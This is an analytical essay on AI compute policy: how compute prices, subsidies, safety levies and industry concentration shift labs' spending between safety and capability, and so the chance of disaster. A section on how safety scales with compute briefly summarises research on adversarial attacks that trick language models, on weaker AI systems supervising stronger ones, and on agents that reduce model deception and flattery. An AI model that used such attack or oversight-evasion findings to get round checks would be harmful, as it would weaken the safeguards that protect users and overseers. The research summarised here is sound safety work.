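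More compute makes a firm more dangerous when the tradeoff is steep (high θ) and safer when it is mild (low θ). Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 2 to the power of α − θβ. With α and β both at 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.84 when θ is 1.5 and about 1.19 when θ is 0.5. A firm that started with odds of nine to one against disaster would end up at about 7.6 to one in the first case and 10.7 to one in the second.

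Firms don't have to change both uses in proportion, however, so the argument needs another step. Take two identical firms that can each cause a disaster, and let h be the chance that a given firm does. Each firm adds compute to each use until another unit is worth only its price. In equilibrium, that gives:

z = ασ(½ + d)h / r

y = βσ[¼ − θ(½ + d)h] / r

If h stayed the same, doubling the price would halve the compute firms use for safety and for performance. But when θ is greater than α/β, halving both makes each system safer, so h falls. Safety work is then less urgent, and firms move some compute from safety to performance. This shift offsets only part of the improvement, because if h returned to its old level, firms would have no reason to shift compute. By the same reasoning, a higher price makes disaster more likely when θ is less than α/β.

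The next table shows the model's solution for two such firms, using invented numbers. The prize is 100, a disaster costs each firm 100, A is 10, B is 1, and α and β are 0.5. Results can be compared only within a row, because changing θ also changes how safe a system is to begin with.

| | Price of 5 | Price of 10 | Price of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster, θ = 0.5 | 17.8% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
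| Chance of disaster, θ = 1.5 | 14.2% | 13.5% | 12.7% |
| Share of compute spent on safety, θ = 0.5 | 44% | 47% | 51% |
| Share of compute spent on safety, θ = 1.5 | 57% | 53% | 49% |

Quadrupling the price of compute has a modest effect, changing the chance of disaster by less than four percentage points in one case and by 1.5 points in the other.

When the tradeoff is steep, a higher price of compute leads firms to devote a smaller share of their compute to safety, yet the chance of disaster falls because the systems are weaker. A regulator who judged firms by that share would wrongly conclude that the higher price had done harm.

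### A lower price for one firm

The principal can also charge firms different prices, for example by subsidizing one firm's cloud computing. The second result is that a large enough subsidy to a single firm can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the principal wants, if the firms lose something in a disaster (d is above zero). The subsidized firm gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to spend its cheap compute on staying ahead and can afford a great deal of safety work.

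A small subsidy can raise the chance of disaster. In the example with θ at 1.5, cutting one firm's price from 10 to 5 raises it slightly, from 13.5 to 13.7 percent. If the firm pays a hundredth of what its rival pays, it wins 83 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster is still 10.1 percent. At one ten-thousandth of the rival's price, the chance of disaster is 4.4 percent. A "sufficient" subsidy may therefore have to make compute almost free.

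If every firm can cause a disaster, the rival also has to become safe. It does when θ is positive, because a firm with little chance of winning builds a much weaker system. But the equations imply that if θ were zero, a weaker system would be no safer, and the rival would remain dangerous however large the subsidy.

Jensen and colleagues point out that the second result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a better system were worth more in itself, the subsidized firm would have a reason to keep spending on performance after its rival fell far behind.

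The effect of a smaller subsidy depends on which firm gets it. The third result concerns two firms that differ only in how productive they are at improving performance. If every firm can cause a disaster and the tradeoff is mild, subsidizing the less productive firm is better for safety. Both firms are willing to invest in safety in that case, but subsidizing the more productive one widens the gap between them and pushes the other to cut back on safety.

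If the tradeoff is steep, neither firm wants to spend much on safety, and helping the laggard catch up makes the race closer and more dangerous. Subsidizing the leader instead relieves some of the pressure on it. Jensen and colleagues think a steep tradeoff is probably the more likely case. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the leader is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case where performance makes safety harder.

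But the leader should not always get a subsidy. In their example, one firm is twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy halves the price a firm pays for compute. Subsidizing the leader is the best policy when θ is moderately high. When θ is higher still, giving no subsidy is safest, though subsidizing the leader is still better than subsidizing the laggard or both firms.

The fourth result concerns two firms that are equally good at safety work, one of which overestimates how much safety it gets for its money. If only the winner can cause a disaster and this firm is overconfident enough, the principal should subsidize its more cautious rival. The overconfident firm does very little safety work, so the priority is to stop it from winning.

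When the firms' beliefs are closer, subsidizing the cautious firm can backfire. An overconfident firm that falls behind may respond by moving even more compute from safety to performance. Subsidizing the overconfident firm instead reduces that pressure, and the cautious firm may not cut its own safety work much in response. When every firm can cause a disaster, subsidizing the cautious firm may be the wrong choice even if beliefs differ widely, because the overconfident firm remains dangerous after it loses.

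Caution can also mean expecting greater losses from a disaster. Jensen and colleagues find many cases in which it is better to subsidize the firm that fears disaster less. In one example, one firm expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as the other, and subsidizing the less worried firm is safer at every value of θ they tried. When they made safety work ten times as productive and performance work half as productive, subsidizing the more worried firm became safer if θ was high enough. A government deciding whether to subsidize the more responsible company would therefore need to know much more than which company that is.

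### Limits of the model

Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically. They chose a range of values for each parameter, had a computer find the equilibrium for each combination, and accepted a claim if it held every time. They describe the claims as robust observations about the model, not strict mathematical results. The first claim has the most support, since the algebra above also backs it for identical firms. The claims about whom to subsidize are harder to check because they depend on several parameters at once.

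Firms cannot enter or leave the market in this model. In reality, a higher compute price might drive out small developers, and a lower one might attract new ones. A large subsidy to one firm might also persuade its rivals to give up, which would eliminate the risk they pose rather than only reduce it.

The firms also make their decisions only once. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety as knowledge that a lab builds up over time, so early work protects every later model. Labs can take the compute for this work from serving customers, which leaves the pace of model improvement unchanged, or from capability research, which slows progress and gives safety work more time to catch up. In the main example, moving a unit of compute to safety from capability research reduces the danger 25 percent more than moving one from customers, but customers then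 wait longer for better models.

A lab that can afford less compute has to decide what to cut. If it fears its rivals, it might ration its customers first to protect its research, and a higher price would then do little to slow the race. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, which imply that at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Rationing them could therefore have protected its research only to a limited extent. However, Gan takes the growth of compute as given, so this model can't show how labs would respond to compute prices.

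Cheaper safety work may also leave firms with an incentive to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can remain in a racing equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop new capabilities. Similarly, in Gan's model of three racing labs, making every lab use 25 percent of its compute for safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent, much less than a shared rule on speed does.

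### When two governments set the prices

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* assumes a benevolent principal that controls the price every firm pays for compute. Real governments control mainly the prices their own firms pay, and they want those firms to win. Jensen and colleagues did not extend the model to rival governments, so what follows is an inference from its equations.

Return to the example with θ at 1.5 and a normal price of 10, and put each firm in a different country. Each government can either leave the price alone or cut it to 5 for its own firm. It values a safe win at 200, twice as much as the firm does, and loses 100 in a disaster. It also counts the full cost of the compute its firm uses. Each cell gives the home state's payoff first:

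| θ = 1.5 | Foreign state: no subsidy | Foreign state: subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Home state: no subsidy | 64.5, 64.5 | 52.9, 67.5 |
| Home state: subsidy | 67.5, 52.9 | 54.8, 54.8 |

The two governments face a prisoner's dilemma, so both subsidize. This raises the chance of disaster from 13.5 to 14.2 percent and lowers each state's payoff by almost ten.

With θ at 0.5, both governments again subsidize and end up worse off, with payoffs of 38.1 instead of 47.6. But this time the chance of disaster falls, from 19.6 to 17.8 percent. Rivalry between governments can therefore lead to subsidies that waste money but make AI safer, if the technology's safety tax is low enough.

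The second result changes most when there are two governments. With a steep tradeoff, giving one firm compute at a hundredth of the normal price lowers the chance of disaster from 13.5 to 10.1 percent. If the other government does the same for its own firm, neither firm has a comfortable lead, and the chance rises to 17.9 percent. So a government could justify an enormous subsidy by the safety of a dominant firm only if the other government didn't respond. Raising the foreign firm's price, as export controls on chips can do, might also create a lead.

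Rival governments would also have trouble following the advice about whom to subsidize. Under a steep tradeoff, a single principal would rather help the more productive firm, but a state whose firm is behind has a strong incentive to help it catch up. Each government may also believe that its own firms are more responsible. Even if one government were right, the fourth result gives little support for a subsidy unless its firms are much more responsible and only the winner can cause a disaster.

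### How safety scales with compute

The direction of the price effect depends on whether θ is greater than α/β, but nobody seems to have measured these numbers together for a frontier developer. Researchers have instead measured how particular safety problems respond to more compute, and their results vary widely.

The most detailed measurements concern attacks that trick a model into misbehaving. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested two families of open models, whose largest members had about 12 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Without safety training, bigger models were not reliably harder to attack. In judging whether film reviews were positive, the smallest model in one family was almost always fooled by one attack, while the largest was fooled less than 20 percent of the time. But in recognizing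 spam, one model was easier to fool than another, despite being more than 50 times larger.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models on examples of attacks. This made the models more resistant, which shows that spending compute on safety can improve it. But when attackers and defenders both doubled their compute, the attackers gained. Their advantage was smaller against larger models and might eventually disappear if the trend continued. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent tests. Larger models took more resources to attack, but their robustness did not necessarily increase to the same degree.

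The model of compute prices leaves out attackers, who benefit from a general fall in the price of compute just as developers do. When attackers are involved, cheaper compute could reduce safety even if developers spent much more on defense.

Compute that a model uses while answering a question may be more helpful for safety. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had two early OpenAI reasoning models use more compute for reasoning. Many kinds of attack then succeeded less often, and some almost never, although there were important exceptions. Longer reasoning often improves a model's answers too, so the same compute can improve both performance and safety, which would imply a low safety tax.

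Whether extra inference-time compute makes a model more robust depends on the setting. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that it also helped smaller open models, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could see their intermediate reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra compute helps most when a model is already fairly robust. If so, cheap compute would improve safety more for developers that had already invested in safety training than for those that had neglected it.

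Some problems probably do get harder as models become more capable. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies how well a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one, using games in which, for example, one player hides a flaw in code and the other tries to find it. The chance that supervision succeeds depends on the abilities of both systems, so a developer that made its main model stronger without improving the supervisor would expect supervision to fail more often, which is what a positive θ means.

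The newest evidence comes from AI agents that do safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model with only a weaker model's guidance. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

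That remarkable return on safety compute did not carry over to a larger system. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production tools, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not drawn out enough of the model's knowledge, and they think the main obstacle to automated safety research is now designing good tests.

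Later work at Anthropic tested conditions closer to production. Claude agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery, and closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score on each. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5's solution used just over 2,000 training examples.

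These fixes had little or no measured safety tax, but Anthropic had told the agents to discard any method that damaged a model's general abilities. The results therefore show that some problems can be fixed with a low safety tax, but not that the tax is low on average. Anthropic also tested only a limited set of abilities and did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. Some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them, and those may matter most in a disaster.

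The share of compute that labs devote to safety is also uncertain. Gan cites an Anthropic estimate, based on rough labels, that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of 2026. Gan assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute it receives. Under this assumption, doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth. Judging by the agents' results, the true gain could be much larger for problems with good tests and close to zero for others.

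If AI agents take over more safety research, compute will replace scarce human researchers and α will probably rise. In the model, that makes cheap compute more likely to improve safety. But the same agents can also do capability research, which would raise β and have the opposite effect.

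## Public compute, conditional subsidies and safety levies

In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model, compute costs a firm the same whether the firm uses it for safety or for capability. But a government can choose who gets cheap compute and what they may do with it.

| Instrument | What it changes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| General subsidy | How much compute a firm buys for every purpose | Taxpayers |
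| Public compute for chosen users | Who can do research; frontier firms' own purchases barely change | Taxpayers |
| Compute on condition of safety work | How a firm divides its compute between safety and capability | Taxpayers |
| Safety levy | How much compute a firm buys, or how much it puts into risky work | Firms, which pass some of the cost to customers |

Jensen and colleagues did not give safety and capability work separate prices, but their equations allow it. The next table extends the earlier example of two identical firms and a normal price of 10. The safety-performance tradeoff is either mild (θ = 0.5) or steep (θ = 1.5).

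| Policy | Price for safety work | Price for capability work | Chance of disaster, mild | Chance of disaster, steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 19.6% | 13.5% |
| General subsidy | 5 | 5 | 17.8% | 14.2% |
| Conditional subsidy | 5 | 10 | 16.1% | 11.9% |
| Levy on all compute | 20 | 20 | 21.6% | 12.7% |
| Levy on capability work | 10 | 20 | 17.8% | 11.1% |

A general subsidy and a levy on all compute each help in one case and do harm in the other, so a government would have to know how steep the tradeoff is. Making safety work cheaper relative to capability work helps in both cases, but the government must be able to tell the two kinds of work apart. If firms could pass off all their work as safety research, the conditional subsidy would become a general one. With a steep tradeoff, that would make disaster more likely than if the government had done nothing. The same mislabeling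 would do less harm under a levy on capability work, because the levy would just collect no money.

Even when firms are honest, a conditional subsidy pays for a lot of work they would have done anyway. In both cases, they would have bought more than half of the subsidized safety compute at full price.

### How big the public programs are

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) invests more than $700 million a year in AI, including research and training as well as computers, according to its page *Super Intelligence* (the administration's new name for AI). Its National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to compute, is still officially a pilot. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run a new operations center for it (Jamison 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). In August 2026 NSF also launched a $100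 million program that will begin with ten regional hubs (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). NSF says the hubs will serve researchers, students and educators.

Europe has larger plans. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a 20-billion-euro fund for up to five "gigafactories", which would combine public and private money and have about 100,000 advanced chips each. By October 2025 the European Union had also chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", public supercomputing centers that start-ups and small companies can use for free. In Britain, the Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, mainly for researchers. India's government had gathered about 38,000 chips by late 2025 and rented them to start-ups, researchers and students for less than a dollar an hour each.

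Chinese cities have subsidized companies more directly. As of 2024, Beijing offered 100 million yuan a year and covered up to 30 percent of a company's compute costs, while Shenzhen offered 500 million yuan and covered up to half, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several Chinese provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips. This subsidy is also conditional, but its condition is easy to check, because an inspector can tell who made a chip much more easily than what research it is used for.

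Most of these programs are tiny next to private spending. According to accounts cited by Gan, Anthropic alone spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about $61 million a day. At that rate, the NSF hubs' entire budget would cover less than two days of spending, as would a year of the Beijing and Shenzhen subsidies combined. India's 38,000 chips equal about 2 percent of the H200s Chinese companies had ordered by January 2026. Only Europe's gigafactory fund is on the scale of a frontier lab's spending, equal to roughly one year of Anthropic's.

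Public compute on this scale can't do much to speed up or slow down the frontier race. It could do more for safety research, which uses far less compute. If about 60 percent of Anthropic's spending that quarter went to research, and the company's rough estimate that 6 percent of that goes to safety is right, its safety work used about $200 million of compute. On those figures, another $100 million would expand safety research substantially while adding a negligible amount to capability research.

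Governments also have a good economic reason to pay for safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that the costs of this research come early and that much of the benefit goes to other companies, so firms probably do too little of it. If some of those companies are foreign labs where a disaster could hurt a government's own citizens, that government gains when they use the results, although one that thought only about profits would see the benefit to foreign companies as a reason to spend less.

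### Rewarding safe firms or penalizing unsafe ones

Conditional subsidies reward careful firms, while levies on risky work penalize careless ones. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and penalties in a race between two developers. The rules resemble those of the race in *Humans Are More Diverse*. A safe move advances a developer 1 step, and an unsafe move is faster but puts the developer's own gains at risk. Over time, developers copy whichever approach has been producing higher payoffs.

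Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of losing everything is below 33 percent, two unsafe developers do better on average than two safe ones, because the extra speed outweighs the risk. Above 78 percent, the danger is great enough that developers abandon unsafe work without any intervention. Between those figures, everyone would be better off if all developers worked safely, but unsafe developers win the prize whenever they race against safe ones, so unsafe work spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and they see a need for regulation only there.

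In their model, a safe developer can penalize an unsafe one by slowing it down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. The penalty also slows the safe developer. Even if both lose the same amount of speed, a penalty strong enough to stop them removes the whole dilemma zone, because the unsafe developer can no longer win. Weaker penalties remove part of the zone.

A safe developer can also reward another safe one by sharing staff or knowledge. This works only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows down the giver. If a reward adds 3 steps per round for the recipient and slows the giver by 1.5, developers that give rewards can compete with unsafe ones once the risk exceeds 44 percent, instead of 78 percent. Safe developers that accept rewards without giving any do even better, so the givers remain rare, but they help safe work spread while they last.

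Penalties usually reduce unsafe work more than rewards do. But very efficient penalties also suppress fast development when the risk is below 33 percent and speed would be better for everyone. Rewards don't cause this problem. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the danger is unknown and penalties when a regulator can tell early that it is high.

That advice may be too lenient toward risky AI development, because in this model an accident hurts only the developer that took the risk. If accidents also hurt other people, fast development would be worth the risk less often, and a strict penalty would be less likely to go too far. The model also has no government. A state could charge an unsafe firm without slowing down a safe one, so a levy should hold back safe firms less than the penalties that Han and colleagues study. The rewards they study, however, make the recipient faster,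 and a rival government might respond to that.

### When one company does less because another does more

Most companies that sell AI products build them on someone else's model, so a subsidy or rule aimed at one company may change what another does. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* examines a compute subsidy for a provider whose model two competing companies train further for their own products. The subsidy leads the provider to charge less for this training. The two companies then train on more data, and their customers get better products.

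Customers always gain from this subsidy, but their gain exceeds the cost to taxpayers only if compute and data preparation are already fairly cheap. When either is expensive, the companies add little training, and much of the money is wasted. As chips get cheaper, a subsidy that once cost taxpayers more than customers gained could therefore become worthwhile. A very high subsidy rate also wastes money, because it pays for training that customers hardly value. The model measures benefits to customers but leaves out safety, so it doesn't account for the possibility that better products are also more dangerous.

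*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* does include safety, and finds that whether a subsidy should go to the AI provider or to the company using its AI depends on who is already doing safety work. Suppose the company wants 10 units of protection against errors. The provider supplies 4 and the company adds 6. If a subsidy raises the provider's share to 7, the company adds only 3, and the product is no safer. Subsidizing the company would work better. But if the provider already supplies all the protection the company wants, the company does no safety work of its own, and the subsidy should go to the provider. The paper's model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, but not catastrophes.

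A safety rule can have an even more perverse effect. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general AI developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's system for a use such as medicine. The developer adds safety first, and the specialist can then add more. In their simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875.

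Now suppose the government requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 it reached without the rule. The developer can then do nothing and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and the product's safety drops to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety in this way, by up to a quarter.

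Regulating both companies can solve the problem. If the developer has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist has to raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it earned without rules. Both would have liked to make that bargain themselves, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule on the specialist alone can backfire under any revenue split that gives both companies a share. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds no such effect from minimum standards. It attributes the difference to the simpler costs in Laufer and colleagues' model and to that model's treatment of competition and bargaining. Until there is evidence on which description better fits real companies, a government that attaches safety conditions to compute for start-ups would be wise to also set standards for the labs that supply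 their models.

### Checking what the chips are for

The same chips can test a model for deception or train its more powerful successor. Suppose a lab uses 94 units of its research compute for capability and 6 for safety, and the government gives it 6 more for safety. The lab can move its existing safety work onto the public chips and use all 100 of its own units for capability. It would then do no more safety research than before and develop capabilities faster, even though an inspector would find every public chip being used for safety. To prevent this, the government would have to check how the lab uses all of its compute, not only the public chips.

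Labs may not have the records for such a check. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company plans as a whole rather than by task. The audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence may not produce these records either, because the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety or require auditors to measure how labs divide their compute.

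Research that Gan cites suggests that monitoring chips could verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. Neither method would show whether a training run was meant to make a model safer or more capable, and some research does both. The AI Futures Project proposes that labs devote a minimum share of compute to "transparent" safety research, which outsiders could at least examine. A government could also give compute to independent researchers, who have no frontier model of their own to advance, or pay labs only for results that others can reproduce.

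Gan's calculations suggest that knowing whether safety work also advances capability is especially important. Gan models safety research in 13 ways and compares a fixed rule with one chosen with full knowledge. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the fixed rule raises the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points relative to the informed rule. In the other three, the difference can reach almost 6 points in the main case, because an informed regulator could have demanded more safety work at the same cost to customers.

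The timing of safety work also matters. In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety at a constant rate lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing most of the extra safety work early lowers it to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. A public program that took years to set up would therefore lose much of its value.

Governments may not want to look too closely, either. In the steep-tradeoff case, with one firm in each country and the state payoffs from the earlier example, each state gets 64.5 without subsidies. If one state halves the price of safety compute for its firm, it gets 65.5 and its rival gets 62.2. If both do, each gets 63.2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state gains by subsidizing whether or not the other does, and both end up worse off than with no subsidies. But when both subsidize, the chance of disaster falls from 13.5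 to 11.9 percent, which would be good for the rest of the world.

However, each state would do better still if it let its firm use the subsidized compute for any purpose. A state that subsidizes alone would then get 67.5 instead of 65.5, and a state whose rival kept to a conditional subsidy would get 65.1 instead of 63.2. A foreign government would therefore find it hard to believe a promise to subsidize only safety work unless it had some way to check.

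### Proposals to tax AI and data centers

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys several taxes on AI that American politicians have proposed. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to finance a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centers' energy use. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

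None of these is designed mainly to make AI development safer. A one-time tax on stock wouldn't make the next chip more expensive, so it would give a lab little reason to change its research. An electricity tax would raise the cost of all computing, including safety research and services that have nothing to do with AI. It would act like the earlier table's levy on all compute, which reduces danger only if the tradeoff is steep.

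Ohio's utilities regulator makes large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule protects other customers from paying for power lines that data centers end up not needing. But a company that has to pay for most of its reserved capacity anyway saves less by slowing down, so a similar rule could make later restraint more expensive.

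A safety levy would be better aimed at capability research. Gan finds that if a lab uses more than about 64 percent of its compute for research, the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research rather than from serving customers. Anthropic may be above that level, but the compute that doesn't serve its paying customers also covers free users and the company's own use, not just research. However, unlike an electricity tax, which needs only a meter, a levy on capability research requires the same inspections as a conditional subsidy.

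Faivre and Cen point out that a tax could pay for the government's own AI experts and auditors. Tax authorities already know how to collect money and audit companies, and the US Senate can pass many tax measures with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. A government could therefore start with a crude tax on electricity or compute, use the money to build its ability to inspect labs, and later tax capability research more heavily than safety work. Until then, the tax would fall on both careful and careless developers, and some might move their computing elsewhere.

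## One national champion or several competing firms

A tax or a subsidy changes what each firm does, but a government can also change how many firms there are. It could merge its leading AI labs, or favor one until the others fall behind, to create a national champion that competes abroad on the country's behalf. The safety argument for a champion has three premises: fewer firms would develop AI more slowly, slower development would be less dangerous, and foreign rivals would not speed up enough to cancel the gain.

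### Do fewer firms develop AI more slowly?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues support the first premise with a model in which an industry's firms share a fixed pool of resources. Each firm divides its part between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to end in disaster. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

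Above a critical number of firms, each firm expects to lose from AGI but races for it anyway. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that means a loss of 100 for every firm, and a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it. With two equal firms, each has a 40 percent chance of winning safely, so its expected gain of 40 exceeds its expected loss of 20. With five, each has a 16 percent chance, so its expected gain falls to 16 while its expected loss stays at 20. But a firm that quit would face much the same danger from the other four and have no chance of winning. In an article about the model from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Bueno de Mesquita says firms may support regulation partly because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

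Gan also finds that more labs race harder, in a model where each lab has its own compute and a new lab takes none from the others. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would reduce the hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The hazard is a running total of danger, roughly equal to the probability of catastrophe when the total is small. N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Both terms grow with N, the first because each lab counts only its own share of the danger, and the second because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

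| Labs | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute used for capability research | Length of dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or several under a common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two | 5.0 points | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6 points | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Apart from the hazard threshold, the row for three labs consists of the scenario assumptions described earlier, and Gan set κ to match them. The prize's share and the speed of compute growth are also assumptions, and the other rows follow from these assumptions. If the danger at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule would lower it to about 4 percent, a much smaller improvement.

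Gan also assumes that an extra lab adds no danger unless it changes how hard the labs race. If each lab instead adds danger of its own, labs can slow down as their number grows. The total danger still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two rivals are the worst case and that more than two are safer. In the model, each player decides how far to loosen the safety limits on its technology. Looser limits make the technology stronger but raise the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everyone. Only the loosest limits chosen by any player affect that chance, so a player gains nothing by being more careful than its least careful rival. All players therefore choose the same limits, and the most reckless player's preferences determine how loose they are.

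If each player values winning half as much as it fears a catastrophe, and a player twice as strong as its rival is four times as likely to win, Polborn's formula gives a 16.7 percent chance of catastrophe with two players, 16.0 percent with three and 14.3 percent with four. The chance falls because a small advantage is less likely to win against many rivals, while a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others it kills. A lone developer would win anyway, so it has no reason to take the risk. The formula considers only small changes in a player's limits. If a slight lead almost decides the contest, a player can gain by moving well ahead, and extra rivals then reduce the danger much less than the formula implies.

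How well rivals can observe each other also matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that advance until they choose to stop for good. A firm keeps going while another month would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the month's chance of disaster. A rival's progress can increase that percentage but never reduces it, so two firms always get at least as far as a monopolist would. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they may not go much further than the monopolist. They may never stop if that information arrives too slowly, and they never stop if each has too little trust that its rival is rational.

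In all four models, one developer is therefore preferable to two. Their results differ on whether five developers should be merged into two, which matters because a government can merge only its own firms.

### Is slower development safer?

In Gan's model, delay helps because safety research continues while capability research slows. At the racing pace, another month of delay lowers the hazard by 10.8 points because labs know more about safety when they build each stronger model, but raises it by 2.6 points because people are exposed to the existing models for another month. If safety research produced no new knowledge, delay would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs.

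Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI less likely to be disastrous when the number of firms is below the critical number, but more likely to be disastrous when it is above. This is probably because extra resources bring the outcome closer. Firms that expect to gain from AGI then have more to lose from carelessness and spend more on safety, while firms that expect to lose from it have less to protect and put more into winning.

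A limit on chips could therefore make a crowded industry safer but lead a concentrated one to cut back on safety. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. A government that limited the number of competitors without supporting the remaining ones might lose some of the benefit.

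### How foreign firms and governments respond

The earlier contest with two firms in each country can test the third premise. Suppose a government can merge its two firms into one, and that the merged firm competes like any other, with no advantage from its size. The home state's payoff comes first:

| | Total effort | Payoffs if winning is worth 100 to a state | Payoffs if winning is worth 200 |
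|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state merges its firms | 75 | 12.5, 12.5 | 62.5, 62.5 |
| Only the home state does | 66.7 | 11.1, 22.2 | 44.4, 88.9 |
| Both do | 50 | 25, 25 | 75, 75 |

If only the home state merges its firms, their effort falls from 37.5 units to 22.2. Foreign effort rises from 37.5 to 44.4, which cancels about 45 percent of the reduction. The race slows, but the home state's chance of winning falls from one half to one third.

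When winning is worth 100 to a state, as it is to a firm, each state wants to merge its firms only if the other state does. When winning is worth 200 to a state, the states face another prisoner's dilemma: each does better to keep its firms separate whatever the other does, although both would gain if both merged. Adding the earlier disaster risk of 0.2 per unit of effort makes merging the better choice whatever the other state does when winning is worth 100, but not when it is worth 200. So a government that cares most about beating its rival has the least reason to slow the race by merging its firms.

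A subsidy works best for a country when the foreign government does not respond, but a merger in this example works best when the foreign government merges its labs too. Even then, each country's champion would still face a rival, which is Polborn's worst case and the two-lab row in Gan's table. Going from three labs to two reduces the danger only about a third as much as a common rule would. A champion that kept the chips of every lab it absorbed might also be faster than either lab in the two-lab row.

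### A common rule instead of a merger

Labs can stay separate and still slow down as much as a single lab would. Under Gan's common rule, all the labs arrive at the same time, so none improves its odds of winning by hurrying. The rule also accounts for the danger to every lab, not only the one doing the research. The labs can still compete for customers.

The rule has to bind every lab. If one of three labs cuts its capability research to the level the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57 percent, only 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each could gain by speeding up again. A less demanding rule that delayed arrival by at most 12 months would lower the chance to 47 percent.

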